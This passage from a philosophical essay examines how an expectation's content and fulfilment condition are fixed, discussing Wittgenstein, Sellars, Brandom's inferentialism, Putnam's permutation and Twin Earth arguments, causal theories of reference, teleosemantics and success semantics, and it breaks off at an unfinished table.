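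Replying to critics in *Aspects of Psychologism*, Crane (2016) concedes that the texts may not fully warrant his interpretation. He still wants to know what, on Wittgenstein's view, connects the fact that the postman came with the fact that Mr Smith came, and he cannot find any answer in the *Investigations*. His own answer is that the two descriptions represent some of the same things in different ways.

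But the question has an ordinary answer that Wittgenstein could also give. Mr Smith works as a postman and was doing the round that morning, so his delivery was the postman's delivery. Both descriptions are true of the same event, and would be even if nobody had ever thought of it in either way.

The best defence of Wittgenstein is that grammar fixes the condition for fulfilling an expectation, while the world fixes which event, if any, meets it. The rules of a race, for example, make the first runner over the line the winner, so a spectator who arrives late and cannot see who is ahead still knows what it takes to win. Crane's neighbour similarly knows what would fulfil his expectation in the sense that she knows the postman would have to bring the mail, but not in the sense of being able to pick out all the people whose arrival with the mail would count. Crane's argument depends on the second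 sense, while the rule for signs concerns the first.

This defends section 445 on a modest reading, according to which someone who knows what is expected needs no further relation, mental or metaphysical, to know what sort of event would fulfil it. It does not defend the stronger claim that grammar fully explains expectations and their fulfilment, which Crane is right to reject. Even in the gun example, the man can know from grammar only that a bang is required, and he has to listen to find out whether there was one.

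### What the rule takes for granted

The rule applies to an expectation only once someone has said what it is an expectation of. If the man who sees the gun expects a bang, a bang would fulfil his expectation, and if he expects a flash, a flash would. Both statements are correct, but neither helps to decide which he expects. Similarly, the rule applies equally well to expecting to catch the train and expecting to meet a friend, so it cannot show which of these the man on the platform expects.

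He could say what he expects, but his words need a content too. In section 432 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that every sign by itself seems dead, and suggests that it is alive in its use. In the next section he imagines ordering someone to raise his arm and raising his own to make the order clear. The demonstration seems unambiguous until one asks how the other person knows that he is to make that movement. Pointing and encouraging gestures do not settle this, since he has to understand them as well. Similarly, Wittgenstein says in section 454 that an arrow points only in the application that a living being makes of it.

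So the content of words has to come from what people do with them, but it is hard to say how. Hacker imagines a pupil whose teacher points at something and says "That is red." The pupil then calls a different colour "red" each day, in a weekly cycle, which is compatible with everything the teacher has shown him. It does not help to say that he is no longer doing the same thing, because by his own standard he may be. Nor does it help to say that the teacher meant something else, if meaning it was supposed to be a mental act that somehow covered every future case in advance. Hacker answers that following a rule is a practice in which people use the word with some regularity, treat that regularity as a standard, and appeal to it when they correct one another.

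This idea is much more substantial than the rule for signs. It gives at least the outline of an explanation of why "bang" concerns bangs, although Wittgenstein did not offer it as one. It leaves open which parts of the practice matter and how much the bangs themselves contribute.

Crane would start instead from mental representation, though he admits that "representation" is arguably just another word for what needs explaining. Hacker goes further and argues that thoughts differ from representations. One can always ask what a representation means, and people sometimes misread one, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask what one's own thought means or to misinterpret it. He also says that thoughts are "all message and no medium", whereas a written sentence has features unrelated to its message, such as the colour of the ink.

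These arguments work against the idea that a thinker reads his own thoughts like a page. They do not show that a brain state cannot have content, because he never has to read his brain states, and the medium could be something he knows nothing about. But Crane does not explain how a brain state would get its content, so he makes no progress on this question.

Some philosophers want to keep the internal relation of the *Tractatus* but drop its metaphysics. Voltolini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Egidi, and Intentionality*, argues that a mental state has its object or content as an essential part. He uses only an undemanding notion of possible states of affairs, without the simple objects. If he is right, the expectation of a bang could not have been the expectation of something else, because a state with another content would have been a different state. This still leaves open why the man at the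 scene is in a state with that content rather than another.

Paternoster grants, for the sake of argument, that only a speaker can think that something is the case. But he argues that a baby or an animal can think of a thing, at least in the sense of having it in mind, and seems to do so by perceiving it, without words. This does not undermine the rule for signs, since we can describe a baby's expectations in our own language and apply the rule to our description. But it is a problem for the further claim, which Hacker makes outright, that thought gets its intentionality from language. In section 444 the man "perhaps" says that he expects his visitor. If he had paced the room in silence, or had never learned to speak, something other than his words would have had to make his expectation one of a visitor.

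## How inferential role could fix what is expected

A man who silently paces the room while expecting a visitor is a problem for the view that expectations get their content from language. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1974) responded with a deliberately simplified theory he called Verbal Behaviorism. On this theory, thinking that p is either saying "p" aloud, candidly and to nobody in particular, or having a short-term propensity to say it. When children learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, they acquire something like an on-off switch, which can block the words without removing the propensity. So the silent man expects his visitor if he would be saying "he'll come in" were he in the mood to think out loud. Sellars thought this account of thinking was incomplete. He accepted that there are inner episodes too, but he held that people conceive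 of them on the model of speech, and that one can explain meaning without mentioning them.

This doesn't explain what a baby or a dog expects, and even for the man it only moves the question from his state to his words. Sellars still had to explain what makes the noise "He'll come in" a statement about a visitor.

### Into language, within it and out again

Sellars explained content by comparing language to chess. A piece of wood is a pawn because of what the players do with it, and a button could replace it if they treated the button the same way. He thought an utterance likewise has its content because of its function in the speaker's language, and that every language needs three kinds of move. In a language entry transition, a speaker responds with words to something she perceives, as when she says "This table is red", or to some state of her own. In an intra-linguistic move, she goes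 from one sentence to another, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". In a language departure transition, she says or thinks "I will now raise my hand", and her hand goes up.

Together these moves cover the whole course of an expectation. Someone sees lightning and says so, infers that thunder will follow, and covers her ears. A few seconds later she says "There's the thunder", which is another entry transition. Russell needed a feeling of expectedness to connect the earlier image with the sound. For Sellars, the inference and the report are connected because the same word occurs in both, much as in Wittgenstein's example of the visitor, and because speakers treat the report as settling whether the conclusion was correct.

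Speakers make these moves without consulting any rule. Sellars compared this to the so-called language of bees, which natural selection has shaped without any bee intending to conform to a pattern. A child's trainers, usually her parents, do the selecting by encouraging some responses and discouraging others. The parents follow rules about what they ought to do, while the child is subject to rules about how things ought to be, such as that she ought to be ready to call red things "red". She can satisfy that rule long before she understands it. If she had to understand the rules of a language in order to learn it, she would already need a language to understand them in.

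Sellars gave more weight to what speakers avoid saying than to what they say. A child who utters "It is not raining" has made a statement only if she would not also think aloud "It is raining and it is not raining" when the weather matters to her. So "There will be a bang" is the sentence it is partly because competent speakers never produce combinations such as "There will be a bang and complete silence".

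Sellars also had an unusual account of "that" clauses. When someone reports that a man expects that there will be a bang, the words after "that" serve as a sample. The audience knows how the sample sentence functions in their own language, and the reporter puts the man's state in the same class as that sentence, much as one might tell a newcomer that the button on the chessboard is a pawn. The report does not describe a relation between the man and a future noise. Wittgenstein's rule for signs applies only once someone has said what the man expects, and Sellars describes what people are doing when they say it.

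Sellars is less clear about what makes a move correct. He writes that a speaker's utterances "tend to occur in patterns of valid inference". "Tend" describes a habit, but "valid" implies a standard. His remarks about training explain how a child comes to meet that standard but not what sets it, since a community could train its children into a pattern of mistakes.

### Keeping score on the noon train

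Brandom's account in *Articulating Reasons* includes standards from the start. He proposes to explain the contents of sentences and mental states first by their role in reasoning, and to explain reference afterwards. Horty (2026), reviewing *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, describes the resulting picture as one of a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. An opponent can give reasons against a claim, and the speaker has to respond to them if she wants to keep it.

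For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, much as one does by signing a contract. A speaker is entitled to a commitment if she can give good reasons for it, is a reliable observer reporting what she sees, or can refer a challenger to someone else who is entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

Suppose that at ten o'clock Ada says of the Leeds train, "The train will arrive at noon", and Ben hears her. He now counts her as committed to this claim and to what follows from it, such as that the train will arrive before one and that anyone who turns up at half past twelve will have missed its arrival. Her claim rules out the train arriving at twenty past twelve or being cancelled. She is entitled to it if she has read the timetable and the board shows no delay, or if the guard told her. Now suppose Ben hears that a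 tree is blocking the line. He stops treating her as entitled to the claim and won't rely on it in his own plans, though she remains committed to it until she takes it back. Ben's running record of these commitments and entitlements is his score. Ada keeps a score too, and at this point hers differs from his.

The inferences in this example vary in strength. If the train arrives at noon, it must arrive before one, but the timetable gives Ada only a good reason for her expectation, which the fallen tree defeats. Brandom describes this as the difference between inferences that pass on commitment and those that pass on only entitlement.

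If someone on the platform at noon says "It's pulling in now", people may conclude that Ada's expectation has come true, and if she says "There's nothing here", they may conclude that it has not. Neither observation report is enough by itself. The first supports the conclusion only together with the claims that it is now twelve and that this is the Leeds train. Disagreements about whether an expectation came true are often about premises like these.

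Inferential role also helps distinguish two expectations the man on the platform might have had, since his behaviour before noon suited both catching the train and meeting a friend off it. "My friend will get off the train" is incompatible with "She missed it at Leeds", whereas "I will catch the train" is not. So if he heard that she had missed it, he would have to give up the expectation about his friend but not the one about catching the train. This is true even if he never hears the news. A causal theorist can also appeal to what the man would have done on hearing the news, but Brandom's account concerns what he would have had to give up, whether or not he would actually have done so.

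Brandom can answer the worry that, on his account, an expectation is fulfilled whenever speakers agree that it has been. Suppose Ada expects the train at noon and it arrives at 11:50. The station clock is ten minutes fast and everyone trusts it, so they all agree that she was right. Brandom can still say that she was wrong, because "The train will arrive at 11:50" is incompatible with "The train will arrive at noon" but, given the bad clock, compatible with "Everyone will agree that the train arrived at noon". So speakers can distinguish what is so from what everyone takes to be so, and their scorekeeping does not change when the train arrived.

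### Do perception and action count?

This example relies heavily on observation reports, and inferentialists disagree about how such reports contribute to content. Most accept strong inferentialism, on which content depends on inferences between sentences and on rules linking perception to speech and speech to action. Hyper-inferentialism counts only the inferences between sentences. Sellars's theory is a form of strong inferentialism, since two of his three moves link language with perception or action.

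Most philosophers have thought hyper-inferentialism hopeless. A person who knew only the moves between sentences might argue flawlessly with the words "bang" and "silence" and still not know which to use when a gun went off. But entry transitions alone are not enough either. Brandom's standard example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. It may be as reliable as a person, but it cannot infer from its squawk that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so for Brandom it has not made a claim.

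*How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023) defends hyper-inferentialism, the unpopular version, and charges that strong inferentialism is viciously circular. A circle could arise from a rule such as "If you hear that there is a bang, you may say 'There is a bang'". Hearing that there is a bang already has the same content as the sentence, so the rule presupposes the content it was supposed to explain. Hyper-inferentialism avoids this problem by leaving out non-linguistic states and using inferences across perspectives instead. For example, a speaker who accepts that Ada has a red ball in front of her and that the light is good may infer that she sees that the ball is red. The paper also argues, against what it describes as the unanimous view, that Brandom is a hyper-inferentialist.

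The charge of circularity works against rules that mention hearing or seeing that something is so. It works less well against Sellars, on whose account speakers respond to objects in perceptual situations. A rule that connects the word "bang" directly with bangs need not assume that anyone already has a state with the right content. But such a rule relates a word to things in the world, which is what referential theorists wanted.

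Ambrus (2009), in *Inferentialism and the Content of Perception*, considers perceptual reports one of the hardest cases for Brandom for a different reason. They contain words that seem to refer to experiences and their qualities, and inferential role does not seem to capture everything these words mean. An expectation of pain raises the same difficulty, but expectations of bangs and trains do not, since public events would fulfil them.

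### What a reporter adds with "of"

If inference is to explain reference, Brandom has to explain what people are doing when they say whom or what an expectation is about. Suppose Crane's neighbour has now learned that the parson delivers the mail on Tuesdays. She can report Crane's expectation as "Crane expects that the postman will bring the mail", using a description he would accept. She can also say "Of the parson, Crane expects that he will bring the mail", though Crane doesn't know the parson is involved. According to Brandom, the words in the "that" clause express what she takes Crane to be committed to, while the words after "of" express a commitment of her own. She replaces "the postman" with "the parson" because she believes that today they are the same man.

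This second way of reporting is useful to the neighbour if she needs to see the parson about a christening, because she can infer from it that she might catch him at Crane's gate. Nobody could infer that from Crane's own words without knowing who had the round. Brandom thinks that words like "of" and "about" exist to let people with different beliefs use one another's claims as premises.

The neighbour's substitution depends on how names and descriptions generally behave in inferences. If the parson is the postman, "The postman came" implies "The parson came", and vice versa. Predicates often allow replacement in one direction only. "He came on foot" implies "He came", but "He came" does not imply "He came on foot". Brandom uses this difference to explain what singular terms are. On his account, the terms that purport to stand for a particular thing are those that take part in two-way replacements.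 He hopes in this way to explain how a word stands for something without assuming that notion at the start.

Crane asked what connects the postman's coming with Mr Smith's coming. On Brandom's account, the premise "Mr Smith is today's postman" connects them, and the scorekeeper can supply it but Crane cannot. The account also explains why we can deny that Crane expected the parson and still say, of the parson, that Crane expected him to bring the mail. The description "the parson" is inside the "that" clause in the first statement and outside it in the second.

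An "of" report fits Crane's case imperfectly, though, because his expectation was general. He expected whoever had the round that day. An "of" report is more natural when Ada watches a particular figure on the far platform and expects him to wave. We can stretch the form to cover the parson, but doing so doesn't change what would fulfil the expectation. A new recruit to the round would fulfil it even if nobody had mentioned him.

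The neighbour could also be mistaken. If she thinks that the baker has the Tuesday round, she will say of the baker that Crane expects him to bring the mail, and judged by her own beliefs she will be right. Brandom can reply that better-informed people will keep a different score, and that someone can claim falsely that "The baker has the round". That seems correct. But then her report's connection to the baker depends on the content of that sentence, so Brandom still has to explain how sentences come to be about particular people and trains.

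### Norms for speakers and states of the world

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, Hlobil and Brandom (2025) compare the norms of a language with the structure of the world it describes. To do this, they connect two formal theories that other philosophers had developed separately.

In one account, Greg Restall and David Ripley explain what follows from what through norms for accepting and rejecting sentences. These norms are bilateral, meaning that rejecting a sentence is an act in its own right and not just a way of accepting its negation. A position consists of the sentences a speaker accepts and those she rejects, and some positions are out of bounds. "The train arrives at noon" implies "The train arrives before one" because it is out of bounds to accept the first and reject the second. Two sentences are incompatible if it is out of bounds to accept both.

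The other is Kit Fine's truthmaker theory. *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics* (Champollion 2024) explains that this theory determines truth with respect to states, such as the gun's firing or the platform's being empty, rather than whole possible worlds. A state verifies a sentence if it makes the sentence true, and falsifies it if it makes it false, in both cases without containing anything irrelevant. So a bang verifies "There is a bang", but a bang plus rain in Oslo does not. The fusion of two states is the state made up of exactly those two. Some fusions are impossible, such as the fusion of the train's being at the platform at noon and its being forty miles away at noon.

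Hlobil and Brandom match the two theories as follows. Let G be a set of sentences and A a further sentence. Then:

*Accepting everything in G while rejecting A is out of bounds exactly when every fusion of states that verify the members of G with a state that falsifies A is impossible.*

For example, a noon arrival verifies "The train arrives at noon", and an arrival at two o'clock falsifies "The train arrives before one". These two states cannot be combined for the same train on the same run, and neither can any other state that verifies the first sentence and any state that falsifies the second. Correspondingly, nobody may accept the first sentence and reject the second. The match partly reflects a choice of definition, because it relies on a new way of understanding consequence in truthmaker theory that Hlobil had proposed earlier, in *The Laws of Thought and the Laws of Truth*. But the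 definition is fruitful, because it reveals a common structure and lets logicians apply ideas from either theory to the other.

Hlobil and Brandom want the match to cover everyday reasoning as well as strict logic. They hold that relations of support are often not monotonic, meaning that an extra premise can spoil a good inference, as the fallen tree spoiled Ada's. They hold that these relations are often not transitive either. "The Leeds train is running by the long diversion" implies "The Leeds train is running", which is a reason to think the train will arrive at noon, but the fact that it is running by the long diversion is not a reason to think it will arrive then.

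This generality requires dropping Fine's usual assumption that every part of a possible state is possible. Under that assumption, adding a state to an impossible fusion can never make it possible, and adding a premise to an out-of-bounds position can never bring it within bounds. But in the tree example, the timetable's giving noon, fused with the train's failing to arrive at noon, must be impossible, while the same fusion with a fallen tree added must be possible. It is hard to accept that the first fusion is impossible in the usual sense, since trains are sometimes late for no reason that anyone discovers. Calling it impossible sounds more like describing what travellers may take for granted. For inferences of this kind, the truthmaker side looks like a copy of the norms, and so cannot give them independent support. The strict inference from "noon" to "before one" does not have this problem.

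Hlobil and Brandom think the common structure matters philosophically because it lets the same content appear both in talk, where it bears on what speakers may accept and reject together, and in the world, where it bears on what can happen together. The idea recalls the *Tractatus*, in which a sentence shares a form with what it depicts, but here the shared form lies in the relations among sentences rather than in the arrangement of names within one. The *Tractatus* also needed something to connect names with objects, and a small model shows that a similar connection is missing here.

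### Swapping the bang and the silence

The model is only an illustration. The language has two sentences, "There is a bang" and "It stays silent". The world has an empty state and two basic states, a bang and a silence, whose fusion is impossible. One can pair the sentences with the states in the normal way or the other way round.

| Sentence | Normal pairing | Swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a bang" | a bang verifies it, a silence falsifies it | a silence verifies it, a bang falsifies it |
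| "It stays silent" | a silence verifies it, a bang falsifies it | a bang verifies it, a silence falsifies it |

On the normal pairing, a bang verifies "There is a bang" and falsifies "It stays silent", while silence does the reverse. Accepting both sentences is therefore out of bounds, and so is rejecting both, but a speaker may accept the first and reject the second.

On the swapped pairing, accepting both sentences or rejecting both still means fusing a silence with a bang. A speaker may still accept "There is a bang" and reject "It stays silent", but a silence now verifies the first and falsifies the second. A speaker can accept each sentence, reject it, do both or do neither, so the two sentences allow sixteen positions. The same nine are out of bounds on either pairing, so every inferential relation in the language stays as it was. But if a man says "There will be a bang", a bang fulfils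 his expectation on the normal pairing, and a silence fulfils it on the swapped one.

Adding sentences does not necessarily help. Suppose a slammed door is a third state, that only one of the three can occur at a time, and that either a bang or a slam verifies "There is a noise". After bangs and silences are swapped, either a silence or a slam verifies it, and "There is a bang" still implies "There is a noise". An asymmetry among the states does help. A bang can have an echo but a silence cannot, so if the model includes echoes, swapping only bangs and silences will change which sentences are compatible. The actual world has many such asymmetries, and perhaps it permits no such swap. But inferentialists who use this reply rely on what the states are like, as well as on how the sentences are related.

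Hilary Putnam gave a related and more famous argument, the permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Imagine a language for talking about two people, with the names "Ann" and "Bert" and the predicate "is asleep". Now let "Ann" refer to Bert, let "Bert" refer to Ann, and let "is asleep" apply to each person just when the other is sleeping. "Ann is asleep" is now about Bert, but it is still true exactly when Ann is sleeping. Putnam showed that one can reinterpret a whole language this way, and concluded that the truth conditions of all its sentences do not fix what its words refer to.

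Putnam's reinterpretation does not change any fulfilment condition. If someone expects that Ann will be asleep, the same event fulfils his expectation before and after the reinterpretation. The swap of bang and silence is more damaging to inferentialism, because it changes the truth conditions of whole sentences while keeping the inferences. But the swap is less general, because it needs a symmetry among the states, whereas Putnam can rearrange objects in any way.

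Observation reports seem to decide between the normal and swapped pairings. People who hear a gunshot say "There is a bang", and people in a quiet room do not. On the swapped pairing, all these reports would be false. So the normal pairing is right, provided that reports have standards of their own, as Sellars's entry transitions do, and that a bang makes it correct to say "There is a bang".

Hyper-inferentialists cannot use this argument as it stands. They have sentences about observation, such as "Ada hears that there is a bang", but the swap can cover these too, by letting Ada's noticing a silence make the sentence true. Putnam answered causal theories of reference similarly, saying that a claim about what causes people to use their words is "just more theory", which one can reinterpret along with everything else. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal theorist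 requires the causes to be there, whatever anyone says about them, and not just that a sentence about them come out true. Strong inferentialists can give a similar reply, since speakers do respond to bangs with the word "bang", and are right to. That reply is unavailable to hyper-inferentialists because they admit only relations between sentences.

A hyper-inferentialist might object that nobody can compare the two pairings without using language, and that even describing the swap requires using the word "bang" in its normal sense. This is true, and it means that no speaker could find out that his own words were paired the wrong way round, but it does not explain why they are paired the right way.

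So a relation between words and events breaks the tie. Inference is still needed, because a bare tendency to respond does not distinguish correct responses from mistakes. Someone who sees a goods train and calls out "The noon train's here" is responding as she would to the right train. When her friends point out that it has no passengers and is going the wrong way, she withdraws the report, which the parrot never does. But the relation between the word and bangs is not itself an inference, and it is the sort of relation referential theorists have in mind. Strong inferentialists and referential theorists therefore disagree mainly about whether inference explains this relation or the relation explains inference. Some philosophers hold two-factor theories, which treat both as basic.

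### Which inferences count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem in *Holism* (1992). If content depends on inferential role, we need to know which inferences belong to the role. Suppose they all do. A railway engineer and a six-year-old both say "The train will arrive at noon". The engineer infers that the points will have to be set by 11:55, and the child infers that Granny will be here for lunch. They would then expect different things, and nobody who disagreed with them about trains or grandmothers could expect what either of them does. Ada's own expectation would also change over time. If she learns at eleven that the train has eight carriages, she will infer something new from its arrival, so she would no longer expect quite what she expected at ten, though she has not changed her mind about when it will come.

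If instead only some inferences count, inferentialists have to separate those that hold because of what the words mean from those that depend on how things happen to be. The step from "noon" to "before one" looks like the first kind, and the step to Granny's lunch looks like the second. But W. V. Quine argued in the 1950s that nobody can draw this line in a principled way, and Fodor and Lepore thought he was right.

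An inferential role theory could require only that roles be similar, not identical. Sellars recognised that people can say the same thing in non-trivially different words, and that his theory therefore needed an account of similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity presupposes identity. To measure how far the sentence's role for the engineer overlaps with its role for the child, we have to count the inferences the two share. They share an inference only if its premises and conclusion mean the same to both of them.

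Brandom has a better answer, because he defines a claim's role by what it commits a speaker to, whether or not she draws the inference. The child is committed to the train arriving before one o'clock even if she cannot tell the time, because she has used a public sentence and other people will hold her to the same consequences as they would the engineer. This handles ignorance fairly well. Disagreement is harder to handle, because what follows from a claim depends on the other premises, and each scorekeeper adds his own. Ada would conclude from "The train left Leeds on time" that it will arrive at noon, but Ben, who knows about the tree, would not.

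Brandom accepts this consequence. He denies that two people can communicate only if they attach the same role to a sentence, and compares them with dancers who take different steps in a single dance. They share the ability to keep track of each other, and "of" reports are one way they do it. This describes much conversation well, but Ben can keep track of Ada's claims about the noon train only if he has the right train in mind. If only further inferences connect his words with hers, he might differ with her about those too.

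Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferential roles do not combine as meanings do. People understand "brown cow" because they understand "brown" and "cow". Yet someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from the phrase, though she would infer it from neither word alone. Hlobil and Brandom's framework contains an answer, because it counts what follows from "It is brown" in combination with other premises as part of that sentence's role. "It is a cow" is one of those premises, so the role of "It is brown" already includes the inference to danger. One can then calculate the role of "It is brown and it is a cow" from the roles of its parts. But this makes the original problem worse, because two people who disagree about whether brown cows are dangerous now assign different roles even to "It is brown".

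For expectations, inferentialists can perhaps settle for less than a shared role. The engineer and the child may draw quite different conclusions from "The train will arrive at noon". But their expectations have the same fulfilment condition if they would agree, however the day went, on whether the train had arrived at noon, with the child relying on someone else to read the clock. This test is coarser than sameness of content because it ignores how each of them thinks of the train, but it settles which events would fulfil the expectation. They would then share mainly the way they and the people they rely on respond to trains and clocks, and a referential theorist would say that this is the place to begin.

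## How a relation to the world could fix what is expected

Two people might draw the same inferences, respond to what they perceive with the same words, and still expect different things. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ fills the oceans and falls as rain there, and at normal temperatures nobody can tell it from water.

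Putnam's example is about what words mean, but it works equally well for expectations. Suppose it is 1750, when nobody on either planet could distinguish the two liquids by chemistry. Nell, on Earth, opens the tap on a barrel and says "Water will come out". Her twin on Twin Earth does and says the same. Each would infer that her cup will get wet, and each would give up her expectation if she learned the barrel was empty. (People are largely made of water, so the twins can't be exact duplicates, but this doesn't affect what they would infer.) Now suppose someone has secretly filled Nell's barrel with XYZ. On Putnam's view, XYZ would disappoint Nell's expectation, though she would never know, and would fulfil her twin's. Putnam (1975) concluded in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that two speakers can be in the same psychological state, counting only what is inside them, while their words apply to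 different things.

This case is harder for inferentialists than the swap of bang and silence. Observation reports settled the earlier case, but Nell would say "That's water" about either liquid.

Inferentialists can reply that a linguistic practice includes more than what one speaker is disposed to say. Nell's parents taught her the word "water" by pointing at H2O. If the barrel holds a different substance from the rivers, she is committed to withdrawing her report, even if nobody ever finds out. The practice also includes experts. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his words "elm" and "beech" still applied to different trees because he relied on people who could tell them apart.

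This reply gives the right answer, but it concedes a lot. Both twins would accept that water is the same stuff as the liquid in the rivers, but this commits them to different things only because their rivers contain different liquids. In 1750 there were no experts who could have made the difference instead. Gilbert Harman held a theory of this kind, in which a state's role includes its causes and effects outside the body. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, endorses Ned Block's complaint that such a theory has all the problems of a theory of reference and offers no new way to solve them. So inferentialists also need to know which relation to the liquid matters.

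### A word's history

Saul Kripke gave an influential answer for names in lectures in 1970, and Putnam gave a similar one for words such as "water". In their view, someone first names a thing, usually in its presence. Other people pick up the name, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on. The first naming and the chain of speakers together determine what the word stands for.

Suppose a boy says "Halley's Comet will come back in 2061". He may know almost nothing else about it, and he may believe that Halley discovered it, though astronomers had recorded it many times before. The comet's return would still fulfil his expectation, because he got the name from a teacher, who got it from a book, and so on back to people who had observed the comet. Perhaps a language model's words could inherit their reference in a similar way from the people who wrote its training text.

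The chain also helps explain how the boy can expect something that hasn't happened yet. The comet's return in 2061 has not caused anything he says, but the comet already exists, and his word is connected with it. The rest of his sentence describes what the comet will do, and the chain does not explain how that part gets its content, since nobody ever pointed at something and named it "will come back" or "not". Kripke said that he was offering a better picture of reference than his opponents had, not a full theory.

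Even for names, the chain depends on mental states that already have content. Each speaker has to intend to use the word as earlier speakers did. Whoever first pointed at a river and said "water" was also pointing at a liquid, a drink and something wet, so presumably what she had in mind settled which of these she was naming. Intending to use a name as others do also doesn't always preserve what it names. Gareth Evans observed that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as others did but mistakenly applied it to the island, which it now names.

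Putnam's verdict on the two liquids is also open to some doubt, because it assumes that being the same liquid means having the same chemical structure. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam could not support this verdict without Kripke's view that substances have essences. Putnam later distanced himself from that view, and the paper considers it untenable given how scientists classify things. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) wrote that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating it. If so, there may be no single answer to whether XYZ would disappoint Nell. Still, if the twins do expect different things, it must be because of the liquids around them, since nothing else differs.

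### Functions and false alarms

A simpler causal theory says that a state represents whatever causes it. This theory would apply to a dog that expects a walk, which has not inherited any words, as well as to Nell, but it makes error impossible. If a man takes a slammed door for a gunshot, the theory implies that his state represents "a gunshot or a slam", so he is right. Expectations are an even greater problem for the theory because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) remarks, tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow.

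Teleosemantics tries to solve both problems by appealing to biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer perform it. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories, hoped to explain error as a similar kind of failure. She distinguished the system that produces a signal from the one that responds to it, which she called the consumer. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger.

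Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general rule. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition under which B would achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys in Kenya look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes sometimes set it off. Most of the calls could even be false alarms, since looking up needlessly does a monkey little harm, while missing an eagle may kill it. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although most never do.

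The theory also applies to states inside a single animal, including expectations. Suppose some state makes an animal flatten its ears. If this protected its ancestors only when a loud noise followed, then the state represents that a loud noise is coming. The theory bases what a state represents on past successes, so the future noise need not have caused anything.

Papineau can also deal with lucky successes like the one in Russell's story of the dog in the coal-cellar. A thirsty monkey sets off towards a stream that has dried up, and comes across a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief was false, because the belief's function was to coordinate the monkey's behaviour with water in the stream.

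It is much less clear exactly what such states represent. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which might be flies, bees or pellets thrown by an experimenter. According to Millikan, the frog's state represents frog food, because catching food helped earlier frogs survive. So a fly or an edible bee makes the state true, and a pellet makes it false. Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that evolution cannot have selected a frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system cannot detect it. She concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Her theory still allows for some errors, such as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch a hand or even its own legs.

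Millikan's answer may also make the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so perhaps the state represents healthy food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the state could represent these further conditions only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of them, which it is not. But if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving shape is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food.

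Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory can give the wrong content. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause and that they enjoy being in. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents a place free of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it. If a kimu climbing the hill expects anything, it surely expects to see something red.

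There may be no definite answer in the frog's case. A person who expected a fly and found a pellet would be surprised and would revise other beliefs, but the frog may have no other states that the difference would affect. If so, a state has more definite content when it interacts with more of the creature's other states, which supports the inferentialist view.

People also expect things that played no part in evolution, such as the return of a comet in 2061. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about desires, such as wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. It suggests that simple beliefs and desires might get their content from functions, and that the concepts in them could then combine in new ways. That seems the right sort of reply, but nobody can judge it until someone works it out in detail.

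### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of him. Suppose instead that it copies the man watching the gun. The copy sees a gun, says "I expect a bang" and covers his ears. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his states have no functions. According to teleosemantics, they therefore have no content, and he has no expectation for the bang to fulfil. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to the general project, in which this was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

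But anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth because of the speakers' histories can't easily make this objection. Swampman has never come across water of either kind, so his history gives no reason to say that his word "water" applies to H2O rather than XYZ. Davidson himself concluded that Swampman would have no thoughts. Defenders of teleosemantics can add that their theory is about what beliefs and expectations really are, and that people may be wrong about this, just as they would be wrong to take XYZ for water.

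Some versions of the theory also limit the problem to Swampman's first moments. Nicholas Shea allows a state to get a function by helping the individual creature that has it survive, so Swampman might begin to have expectations soon after he first escaped from an alligator. It is still hard to believe that he expected nothing when he first covered his ears, since his behaviour needs explaining as much as the original man's does, and the same brain states would explain it.

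### What would make an action succeed

Success semantics does not depend on history. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken's belief that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous might just consist in not eating such caterpillars, which is useful only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this in 1990 into a general theory in which a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it helps to cause fulfil the desires behind them.

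The man on the platform is a good test, since his behaviour up to noon does not show what he expects. On Whyte's theory we should also consider what else his state would lead him to do if he had other desires and beliefs. Here are three possibilities:

| What he wants | What else he believes | What he does | When this succeeds |
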